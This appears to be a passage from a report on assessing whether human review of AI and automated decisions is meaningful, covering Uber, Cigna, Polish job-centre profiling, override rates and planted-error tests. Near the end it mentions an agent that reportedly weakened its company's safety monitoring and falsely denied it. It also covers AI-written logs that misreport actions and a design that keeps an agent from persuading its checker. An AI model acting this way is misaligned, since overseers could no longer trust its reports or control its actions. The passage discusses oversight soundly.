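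Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They divide the work into monitoring and intervention. To monitor well, reviewers need to have the right information, notice what is important in it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need permission, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and the intervention has to be practical. This last requirement, mostly implicit in the 2024 conditions, covers how much effort and money an intervention takes and how often reviewers have to intervene.

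Their framework also covers people who never see a case as it happens, such as an engineer who watches for a gradual decline in accuracy or a compliance officer who can order the system to be retrained. This prevents an assessor from condemning a whole organisation because its front-line reviewers are weak. But each extra layer also gives people someone else to rely on. When the researchers applied their template to a hiring system, they found two official overseers, each of whom might leave the work to the other.

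In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish "control", meaning operational measures that act before or during a decision, from "oversight", meaning review after the event or the work of setting policy. The other frameworks treat the two together. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, a committee that must approve a loan before payment exercises control, and a panel that audits last quarter's loans exercises oversight. The audit can prevent future losses only if someone has the power to change or stop the lending system, so preventive oversight always depends on control. The distinction is useful even to someone who calls both activities oversight, because it prompts them to check when a reviewer's decision arrives. A committee that meets on Thursdays cannot stop loans that the bank pays within ten minutes.

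They also put the burden of proof on whoever deploys the system. They do not accept a statement that there is a human in the loop as proof, because some systems include a person to meet a requirement and are not built to respect that person's judgement. The deployer has to name each risk, explain how the review addresses it, and state how the review could fail. A team at the lowest of their five maturity levels has not defined its risks, and they would treat its controls as false assurance.

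For a rough figure, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose a committee examines half of the recommendations, recognises 40 percent of the errors in those it examines, and manages to correct 90 percent of the errors it recognises. It then deals with

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18,

or 18 percent of all errors. If the committee doubled its coverage without losing quality, the figure would be 36 percent, but with the same staff detection would probably fall. The formula assumes that errors are equally common in the cases nobody examines. It understates the work of a committee that picks out the riskiest ones.

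The three frameworks can disagree about the same body. A credit committee might have every power and good intentions, and an AI system that made no errors this year. It would meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. It could show little effect by Gaube and colleagues' standard, because there was hardly any harm to reduce, and Manheim and Homewood would want an argument that it would catch the failures the bank expects. Sterz and colleagues' conditions are the best place to start because an assessor can check them before anything goes wrong, but only the effect on outcomes can confirm that they are sufficient. All three frameworks focus on reducing risk, so they fit a credit committee better than a council that has to choose between legitimate preferences.

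### How law separates involvement from a token gesture

Under European data protection law, the rules for a decision depend partly on whether a person's involvement in it counts. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that there are exceptions, for instance if the person consents or the decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

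Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It arguably does not apply when a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, so a company could escape the ban by having someone click a button. European regulators therefore treat a decision as fully automated if employees merely rubber-stamp it. Their guidelines require more than a symbolic intervention, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, according to the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023).

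The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal has interpreted this right as covering only fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this interpretation because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes, and prefers the broader one that the Austrian data protection authority adopted in 2020. The narrow interpretation gives a company a legal motive to present its human review as meaningful, because doing so may spare it both the ban on fully automated decisions and the duty to explain its software.

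Britain has since written the test into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Before that change, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, told reviewers in its guidance to weigh the recommendation against other information, and told organisations to give reviewers the authority to go against it.

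Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems in use. They must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A court applying Article 22 of the GDPR looks at what people did in a particular decision, while Article 14 is mostly about what the system's design allows them to do. A company might therefore satisfy much of Article 14 by providing a working stop button, even if its staff are too busy to use it.

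These high-risk obligations do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that they have applied since 2 August 2026, which was the original date. Until the new dates, an organisation that claims to comply with Article 14 is describing its preparation for a future duty.

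### What Uber could not show

The most thorough court test of a human review so far involves four drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber told each of them that it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud. The drivers lost their income from the app, and argued in court that software had made the decisions without meaningful human intervention.

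Uber described a two-step procedure, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati. A program first looked for several kinds of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to analyse other facts besides the program's output. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, adds that both employees had to agree before they could deactivate an account, so on paper either of them could have prevented it.

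The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021 and ruled that the decisions were not fully automated, largely for a procedural reason. Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and Gellert and colleagues point out that the drivers had not contested Uber's description of its team. The court therefore accepted that a review existed without testing how it worked.

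On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or given them a chance to respond. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, Uber said that staff in Kraków investigated every fraud signal manually, but it gave no examples or figures for cases in which they had talked to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide. The court concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by Fountain Court, the London chambers of a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer.

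The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber said, without being contradicted, that it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation. The court found that this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. An interview is useful evidence because it can produce facts that the software did not have, but it is still weak evidence of control, since Uber deactivated this driver too. An assessor would want to know how many drivers kept their accounts after an interview.

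The court found that Uber had not shown enough to conclude that its employees in Kraków made a difference, but it did not establish that they never opened a file. Case notes recording facts missing from the fraud alert would have helped Uber's case, as would a count of the alerts its staff had dismissed. If such records existed, they should have been easier to produce than a description of the protocols. An assessor can ask for the same records, but should allow that a small organisation may do real work and keep poor notes.

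Uber also argued that explaining its fraud checks would expose trade secrets, but the court rejected this as a reason to withhold everything. In October 2023 the District Court ruled that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, at €4,000 a day, for its delay in complying, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023).

In a later case, Uber and the Dutch data protection authority disagree even about whether a person acted, which good system logs ought to settle. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over other deactivations between 2018 and 2022, some for suspected fraud and some for low customer ratings. The French data protection authority, CNIL, which had received the original complaint, gives the reason as the "complete absence of human intervention" in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber replied that it had never automated permanent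 deactivations and that its brief suspensions for suspected fraud became permanent only after human review, according to Toby Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also said that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It has appealed, and there was no final judgment when the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* appeared in October.

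### What a refusal costs

Uber's two-person rule gave each employee a veto. Whether a reviewer uses such a veto depends partly on how much trouble it causes, so the assessor should follow one approval and one refusal from beginning to end, ideally by watching a reviewer do both on a test case, because a manager may believe that refusing takes one click and not know about the form that opens afterwards.

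An assessor first needs to establish who can refuse a recommendation. In some organisations a reviewer can only escalate a case to a supervisor, who may approve it without reading the objection. The assessor also needs to check what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond. If a recommendation takes effect automatically after 24 hours, it will go through when the reviewer is ill or too overloaded to examine it.

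The next step is to compare the work needed to reject a recommendation with the work needed to accept it. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends what officials should do next in migrants' cases. In November 2024 The Guardian described the tool's training manual, which the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. Officials who rejected a recommendation had to write an explanation and tick boxes for their reasons, while those who agreed only had to click a button. The Home Office replied that the tool follows rules rather than learning from data, and that a person remains responsible for each decision. However, the official is responsible either way, and agreeing still takes much less work.

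Some simple arithmetic shows how such a difference affects decisions. Let *v* be how much a reviewer personally values stopping a bad loan, measured in minutes of effort, and let *c* be the extra minutes a refusal takes. The reviewer will refuse only if the chance *p* that the recommendation is wrong satisfies

*p* > *c* / *v*.

Suppose a reviewer is willing to spend up to an hour to stop a bad loan. If the form for refusing a loan takes 20 extra minutes, the reviewer will refuse only when more than 33 percent sure that the loan is bad. If the form takes 45 minutes, the threshold rises to 75 percent. If a bad loan costs the bank €50,000 and refusing a good one costs it €5,000 in lost profit, the bank should refuse whenever the chance of a bad loan exceeds about 9 percent. The reviewer with the 20-minute form will therefore, without being told to, approve loans with a risk between 9 and 33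 percent that the bank should refuse. Real reviewers do not calculate like this, but the extra work almost certainly pushes them toward approval.

Refusals also take time away from other cases. The loan officer described earlier had seven hours for 84 files, or five minutes each. If refusing a file takes 20 extra minutes, ten refusals use 200 of the day's 420 minutes and leave 2.6 minutes to read each file. Even a conscientious officer who refuses more files would therefore have to read less carefully.

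Some difference in effort is justified. An applicant who is refused a loan deserves reasons, and having to write them down discourages reviewers from overriding correct recommendations on a hunch. Sterz and colleagues note that people sometimes trust their own judgement too much and reject accurate output. A fairer design would ask for a short reason whether the reviewer accepts or overrides the recommendation. This might not work for long, because reviewers can paste the same sentence into every approval, but it at least removes the reward for agreeing.

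Targets can discourage staff from rejecting a program's recommendations even if the software makes it easy to do so. nH Predict, a program used by a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth, estimates how long an older patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. STAT, a health news site, reported in November 2023 that managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the program's estimate, down from 3 percent the year before. For a single 20-day stay, 1 percent is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to the average of many patients, an employee who extended one stay would need to shorten another. UnitedHealth said the program serves as a guide and does not make coverage decisions. Families of patients sued. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead, without deciding whether the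 program had determined anyone's care.

If STAT's account is right, this case is stronger evidence of a lack of control than the extra form in the Home Office, because a narrow target can make disagreement count as failing at the job rather than just make it tiresome. Gaube and colleagues also list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the threats to oversight. An assessor should read bonus rules and appraisal forms as closely as the oversight policy, since staff may be appraised on cases closed per hour even when the policy encourages independent judgement.

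Finally, the assessor should ask what happened to the last reviewer who refused. The answer should include a name, a date and a result. If a manager reversed the refusal, the assessor should check whether the manager gave a reason connected with the case. The assessor should also find out whether the reviewer still handles similar cases. A single transfer soon after a refusal may be a coincidence and doesn't prove retaliation, but colleagues who believe it was retaliation will be less willing to refuse. Private interviews are better for this than group meetings, and former employees may speak more freely than current ones, though some will have grievances.

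If nobody can remember a refusal, the AI may have been right every time, or the body may be new. Refusing may also be so burdensome that people have stopped considering it. The assessor can distinguish these possibilities later by giving the reviewers cases with known errors. A body that passes the check of powers has only shown that it could exercise control, since people with every necessary power can still approve cases without reading them.

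### Questions and the documents that answer them

Documents people created during their work are better evidence than answers prepared for the assessor. Where the table calls for personal records, the assessor may need consent or a version without names.

| Question | Document |
|---|---|
| What does the body exist to prevent or decide? | Its founding document, compared with the assessor's own dated note |
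| What happens if nobody acts? | The software settings that show the default and any time limit |
| Which facts can reviewers obtain without the AI? | Access permissions and a complete case file with the originals |
| Can they judge those facts? | Job requirements, training records and results of unaided tests |
| How long do they have for each case? | Staff schedules and daily case numbers |
| Who can refuse, and who can reverse a refusal? | The written delegation of authority and a list of reversed refusals |
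| Does a refusal take effect before the harm would occur? | Time-stamped logs of a real refusal or a drill |
| How much more work is it to refuse than to approve? | Screen recordings of both, from start to finish |
| What do the reviewers' targets reward? | Bonus rules, appraisal forms and messages about targets |
| What happened to the last person who refused? | The case file, later work assignments and notes of a private interview |
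| Can the person affected add information before the decision? | Letters and interview notes, with the outcome of each case |
| When did a reviewer last change an outcome, and why? | A case note containing a fact that was missing from the AI's output |
| Why does the organisation believe that the review is sufficient? | A list of risks, with the ways the review could miss each one |

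## Reading approval rates, review times and overrides

Once an assessor knows what powers a credit committee has, they can learn a good deal from existing records about how it uses them, before running any test. Review software often logs when someone opened a case, which documents they looked at, what they decided and when. These records take little effort to examine, and most date from before anyone planned an assessment.

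### What a low override rate can mean

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that human reviewers reject or change. A very low rate can mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, or that the AI is accurate enough to rarely need overruling. If the AI is right 999 times in 1,000, attentive reviewers will overrule it about once in 1,000 cases, and reviewers who approve nearly everything unread may overrule it just as often.

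Reviewers may also leave a system's output alone even when they disagree with it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring program, much simpler than today's AI, to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors could change the computed profile but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. Counsellors had to justify each change in writing, and the software warned them that it recorded all changes.

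The counsellors mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Confidence in the program does not explain why they made so few changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44 percent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. This evidence does not show how many profiles were wrong, so the 0.58 percent does not measure how well the counsellors reviewed them.

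The program ended for a different reason. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the program could use, and the government then moved to abolish it by December 2019.

### A ceiling on the catch rate

To interpret an override rate, an assessor needs to know how often the AI is wrong. One way to find out is a blind re-decision, in which qualified people decide a random sample of cases again from the original files, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the earlier decision. The assessor draws the sample from all the AI's recommendations, including any that reviewers overrode. Where the new answer differs from the AI's, another expert decides which was right.

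Suppose the AI makes *N* recommendations, a share *e* of them is wrong, and reviewers override a share *r*. There are then *eN* errors and *rN* overrides. Reviewers can stop an error only by overriding it, so they cannot have caught more errors than they made overrides. Dividing both by the number of errors gives

catch rate ≤ *rN* / *eN* = *r* / *e*.

The catch rate reaches this ceiling only if every override corrected an error.

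For example, suppose a bank re-decides 400 random cases and finds that the AI got 12 wrong, or 3 percent. Its reviewers override 0.5 percent of the AI's recommendations. In 10,000 cases, the AI would make about 300 errors and the reviewers would override it about 50 times, so they would catch at most about 17 percent of the errors.

For a sample of 400, the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate, the range of rates reasonably compatible with the sample, runs from about 1.56 to 5.18 percent. The table gives the ceiling at each end of this interval and at two lower error rates for comparison.

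| AI's true error rate | Errors in 10,000 cases | Overrides | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.18% | 518 | 50 | 10% |
| 3% | 300 | 50 | 17% |
| 1.56% | 156 | 50 | 32% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 50 | 100% |

The reviewers miss two thirds of the errors even at the end of the interval that favours them. If each file takes half an hour, producing this finding takes 200 hours of expert work, and the bank does not have to change how it operates.

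The calculation is uninformative when the AI's error rate is below the override rate, here 0.5 percent, because reviewers then make more overrides than there are errors and could have caught all of the errors or none. A sample of 400 with no errors is just as uninformative, since the true error rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.9 percent.

A low ceiling on the share of errors caught is strong evidence of weak review. Review can also be weak when the ceiling is high, because reviewers may have overridden the wrong cases. The assessor can get a better estimate by reading the overrides. If 30 of the 50 overrides corrected a real error, the reviewers caught about 30 of the 300 errors, or 10 percent.

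The result also depends on what counts as an error. Experts disagree about borderline loans, and if 4 of the 12 decisions counted as errors are defensible, the error rate falls to 2 percent and the ceiling rises to 25 percent. Reviewers might also catch few errors but most of the dangerous ones, and repeating the calculation for large loans alone could help check this. When a city council chooses between legitimate preferences, there may be no error rate to estimate.

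### Approvals of commands and of plans

The override rate can depend greatly on what people are reviewing. In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it runs certain commands. It can also present a plan for the user to approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of the permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans.

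Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands without reading them. That may well be true, but the rate alone doesn't show it, because most of the commands were probably safe. If fewer than 3 percent were dangerous, users could have rejected every one. Better evidence comes from a trial in which Anthropic planted dangerous commands and testers approved most of them.

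The gap between 3 and 39 percent is more informative than either figure because it suggests that the kind of decision matters as well as the person. A plan describes what the agent is about to do, so the user can compare it with what they wanted while changing course is still easy. With permission prompts, users make dozens or hundreds of small security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. A rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error, though, since the user may only have preferred another approach. The people who use plans may also be more careful than those who don't.

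An assessor should calculate override rates separately for each kind of decision, because a combined rate would not show which decisions the reviewers influence. For example, a committee that often sends back the AI's lending policy but never an individual loan decision may have influence over the rules but none over how the AI applies them.

The 97 percent also excludes every command that ran without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some commands automatically, a share growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts.

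Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions. Standing rules allow 600 of them without a prompt, and the user refuses 12 of the other 400. The user has refused 3 percent of the prompts but only 1.2 percent of the actions. If the AI's error rate covers all 1,000 actions, the ceiling on the share of errors the user caught is 1.2 percent divided by that error rate. With an error rate of 3 percent, the ceiling is 40 percent. Using the refusal rate for prompts instead would wrongly raise it to 100 percent.

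In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. With this check, no person decides on most commands, so anyone reading later records will need to find out whether a person or a program made each refusal.

### Time taken and files opened

Review times are hard to interpret without knowing how long a proper review takes. The assessor can estimate this by asking a few experienced people to review a sample of files properly and noting the fastest time. If nobody can do it in under eight minutes, and 70 percent of approvals took less than one minute, then at most 30 percent received a proper review. The benchmark should be the fastest time rather than the average, because an expert may know which two pages matter and skip the rest.

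In Poland the counsellor's main task was to interview unemployed people. The program took the answers to eight of its 24 questions from data the job centre already held, which left 16 for the interview. Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds per question. In 2015, 69 percent took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude that counsellors probably did not ask some of the questions directly. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, so lack of time explains this better than lack of interest.

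The best-known case of very short reviews is that of the US health insurer Cigna. Laws in many US states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described Cigna's PXDX system. A program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it, and sent mismatches to the company's doctors for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing the patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

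According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The monthly totals would have raised the same suspicion without any timing data, because one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. A doctor who did nothing else for eight hours a day over 42 working days would have had ten seconds for each.

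Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that patients had already received the care in question. It did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge let a proposed class action go ahead in part, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. Courthouse News reports that the judge did not rule on the merits and dismissed three plaintiffs' claims because, according to Cigna, the program had not evaluated their cases. Both sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, after Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a court filing from that month, *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed]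 Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In it, both sides proposed a schedule that gives them until March 2027 to argue over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

Timing evidence is much weaker when it comes from memory. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. One unnamed source, quoted in an excerpt on Longreads (2024), said they normally gave each target about "20 seconds" before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male.

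Israel's military, the IDF (2024), denies that Lavender selects targets. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. It says an analyst must assess each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) calls the two accounts "at least partially consonant", since both have a person approving each target. But the IDF is describing its procedures, while the source is describing what happened in practice. Records of which intelligence the analysts opened, how long they spent on it and how many suggested targets they rejected could help show whether practice matched the procedures, but the IDF's statement gives no such figures, so the 20 seconds still rests on one person's account.

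Records of which files a reviewer opened are often better evidence than the time taken. If a loan officer approved a loan without opening the accounts, it doesn't matter much whether the approval took one minute or ten. The assessor should count only documents that the AI did not write. If some errors can be found only in the accounts, and officers open the accounts in a random 15 percent of cases, they will catch at most about 15 percent of those errors. They can catch more if they are good at picking suspicious cases, and comparing error rates in the opened and unopened files would show whether they are.

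### Changes over time and between reviewers

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that checks lasting under a minute would probably result from a mix of fatigue, pressure to approve many targets and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily). Records can help separate these causes. Fatigue should make reviews shorter and overrides rarer towards the end of a shift, while pressure should do so whenever the caseload rises, at any time of day. The assessor has to compare similar cases, because an office that handles its hardest files in the morning will tend to have shorter reviews in the afternoon even if its staff are not tired.

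Trends over months or years are harder to interpret. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders might detect a loss of control over AI. They conclude that operators review an AI agent's output less critically as it proves useful, so investigators need to watch how people respond to the agent as well as what it does. This is expert judgement, not measurement, but an organisation can look for the pattern in its own logs.

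Claude Code's approval rate, for instance, has risen to 97 percent from the 93 percent reported in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The share of prompts that users refused therefore fell from 7 to 3 percent. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have become better at proposing commands they want. The two posts may also have counted different prompts.

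Repeating the blind re-decision each year can show whether overrides fell because the AI improved or because review weakened. Suppose reviewers at the bank used to override 2 percent of recommendations when the AI was wrong in 4 percent of cases. They could have caught at most 50 percent of its errors. If the override rate has since fallen to 0.5 percent and the error rate only to 3 percent, they can now be catching at most 17 percent. The AI's improvement is far too small to explain why reviewers override it a quarter as often.

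Differences between reviewers are most useful when the software assigns cases at random, because everyone then receives about the same share of errors. If one officer overrides 2 percent of recommendations and a colleague 0.1 percent, they cannot both be responding well to the same AI. If the AI is wrong in 3 percent of cases, the colleague catches at most about one in 30 of its errors. But when overrides are few, reviewers can differ by chance alone. Officers who all override 0.5 percent in the long run will have anywhere from about one to ten overrides in 1,000 cases.

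In Poland, 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. If each had profiled 234 people, the average caseload, and all had been equally willing to make changes, about 74 percent would have done so. The comparison is rough because caseloads varied, but it suggests that some counsellors made changes regularly while others never considered it. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff in many areas effectively left the final decision to the computer, while those in other areas treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish program, attributes such differences to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A reviewer with no overrides may therefore be working under a manager who discourages them.

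### Who wrote the reasons

Many procedures require reviewers to state their reasons. The simplest way to check where the wording came from is to compare each statement with the AI's output and with the reviewer's other statements. If 180 of 200 approvals repeat the AI's wording, the statements show very little about what the reviewers thought. The reviewers may still have read the files, since a busy officer who agrees with a good summary has little reason to rephrase it. Original wording is also weak evidence of review, because a reviewer can paraphrase a summary, or ask another AI to do so, without opening the file.

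The content of reviewers' statements is a better guide than their style. The assessor can count how many of 50 statements contain a fact missing from the AI's output. Such facts would also have helped Uber in court. Even careful reviewers will often have nothing to add, so a low count matters most in cases where the AI left out something important.

Cigna denied a patient's claim for a $350 blood test through PXDX, in a letter that bore a doctor's signature and said the test was not "medically necessary." If the former employees are right, a program had matched the claim against a list and the doctor had not opened the file. The patient appealed, and seven months after the test an independent reviewer found it justified. Such reversals are useful evidence, but a low number of appeals is not reassuring, because Cigna itself expected only 5 percent of people to appeal a PXDX denial.

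### When the records mislead

Batch approvals can make careful people look careless. An officer might read 50 files over a morning and then submit all 50 decisions within ten seconds. The decision log would look the same if the officer had read none of them, so the assessor needs to check whether anyone opened the files earlier. Batches can also hide carelessness if the software records an equal share of the whole session as the review time for each case.

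Idle screens, by contrast, make reviews look longer than they were. Suppose an officer decides nine cases in ten seconds each, then opens a tenth and goes to lunch for an hour. The average is just over six minutes per case, which looks reasonable, but the median is ten seconds. Medians and the share of very fast decisions are therefore safer measures than averages. Records of scrolling or page views help a little, although a reviewer who knows about them can scroll without reading.

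Some of the most effective objections never reach the formal record. A loan officer who distrusts a recommendation may phone the branch and have the application withdrawn before the committee sees it. In Poland, counsellors had to fit people's answers into fixed categories, which gave them influence over the score before the program calculated it. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so some staff chose the closest available answer. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automated score. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), by the same two researchers, describes staff working around the algorithm without openly correcting it. The 0.58 percent therefore understates the counsellors' influence. That influence wasn't always good for the people concerned, since job centres offered almost no help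 to those in the third profile.

An assessor can look for informal objections by comparing the AI's first output with the version that reached the formal step, and by checking for withdrawn cases and related messages. Recordings are better where people meet to discuss cases. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range risk scores but paid attention to extreme ones. A count of overrides would not have shown this, because a caseworker who ignores a mid-range score has not rejected anything.

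The most serious problem arises when the AI system under review also writes the log. A summary of an agent's work may leave out a step, or describe an action as approved when the user approved something narrower. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

Anthropic built the automated checker for Claude Code with a similar risk in mind. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision by, for instance, claiming that the user had already agreed to something. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the checker was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

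An assessor can first examine what the system did, then read its explanation. The record of actions should come from software that the AI cannot edit, and it should agree with a source outside the review process. At a bank, the assessor could pick 50 payments from the bank's accounts and trace each one to an approval in the record. A payment with no matching approval would mean that the record is incomplete and that the bank's override rate and review times cover only some of its decisions.

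## Planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them

A planted error is a known fault that an assessor harmlessly adds to the material under review to see whether reviewers catch it. At a bank, the assessor might edit one of the AI's summaries to leave out a lawsuit against the applicant, then see whether the loan officer approves the loan. Because the assessor knows how many errors were planted, they can calculate the catch rate directly, without having to estimate how many errors there were to catch, as they would with ordinary records.

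### Fake weapons and a fake medical device

Organisations tested reviewers this way long before they had AI to review. Route Fifty reported in *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to start showing false weapons to airport security staff. The system adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag and records whether the screener reports it. It was also meant as training, because real weapons are so rare that screeners get little practice at finding them, and people are worse at spotting things they seldom see.

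The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, used a planted fault to test ethics boards that review medical research. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that GAO investigators had invented a device to help women heal after surgery, a company to make it and a researcher with a counterfeit medical licence. They sent three commercial boards a plan to study the device. One board asked for simpler language in the consent form, then approved the study by seven votes to none, noting that the device was "probably very safe". It had accepted a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device, though a quick search of the FDA's database would have exposed the error.

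An employee of the second board called the plan "junk", and a member of the third called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". These reactions show that competent reviewers could find the fault by reading the plan, which makes the approval much more informative. But GAO tested only three boards and chose them partly because they required little paperwork, so the results can't show how common weak boards are.

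### Choosing faults that matter

The best source of faults to plant is the assessor's note on what the body exists to prevent. A misspelled name would test a credit committee on the wrong thing. Past failures are another good source. GAO based its fake product on a real one that the FDA had withdrawn from the market, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*. A bank that has re-decided a sample of its cases can plant copies of the errors it found.

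Reviewers must have a fair chance of finding each fault. Before the test, the assessor can give a few experts plenty of time with the files and drop any fault that none of them finds. Placing faults at different depths also helps, because each depth gives a different clue about how reviewers work.

| Planted fault in a loan file | Where the officer could find it | What a miss suggests |
|---|---|---|
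| The AI recommends approval, but its own summary lists reasons to refuse | On the first screen | The officer did not read the summary |
| The summary leaves out a lawsuit | In the applicant's documents | The officer relied on the summary |
| The business has counted the same revenue twice | In the original accounts | The officer did not open the accounts or could not interpret them |

Testing only easy faults can make weak review look excellent. Suppose 20 percent of the AI's real errors are easy to see and 80 percent are hidden in the accounts, and that officers catch 95 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hidden ones. A test made up of easy faults would give a catch rate of 95 percent. The officers' catch rate for real errors would be

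0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 20% = 35%.

Airports have a milder form of this problem. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The average catch rate rose to about 90 percent, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had come to recognise the images. When the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items, screeners caught 79 percent of the items. Screeners who did well on the planted images also tended to do well in these covert tests, so the images measured a relevant skill but overstated screeners' ability. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90 percent.

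### Making planted errors look ordinary

A reviewer who recognises a test will probably be more careful than usual. To avoid this, the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, has hidden test cases among real evidence since 2015. Analysts recognised only 51 of the 901 test cases they completed by 2018, as Hund, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. Some practitioners had considered hiding tests this way practically impossible, according to Undark (2026). Slides from the laboratory's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) show that it was still submitting such cases at the end of 2025.

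*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains how the laboratory runs its blind tests. A quality team that does no casework buys blood with a known alcohol level, in the same tubes the police use. It gives each sample a police case number that fits the current sequence and submits it in the name of a real officer who has agreed to take part. Small details still give some tests away. Analysts noticed that the quality team's handwriting was easier to read than a police officer's. One recognised a fake piece of evidence from the position of the fingerprints, because "no one holds a crowbar like this". Once, several test samples with nearly consecutive numbers ended up in the same rack, so the laboratory now puts at most one test sample in each rack.

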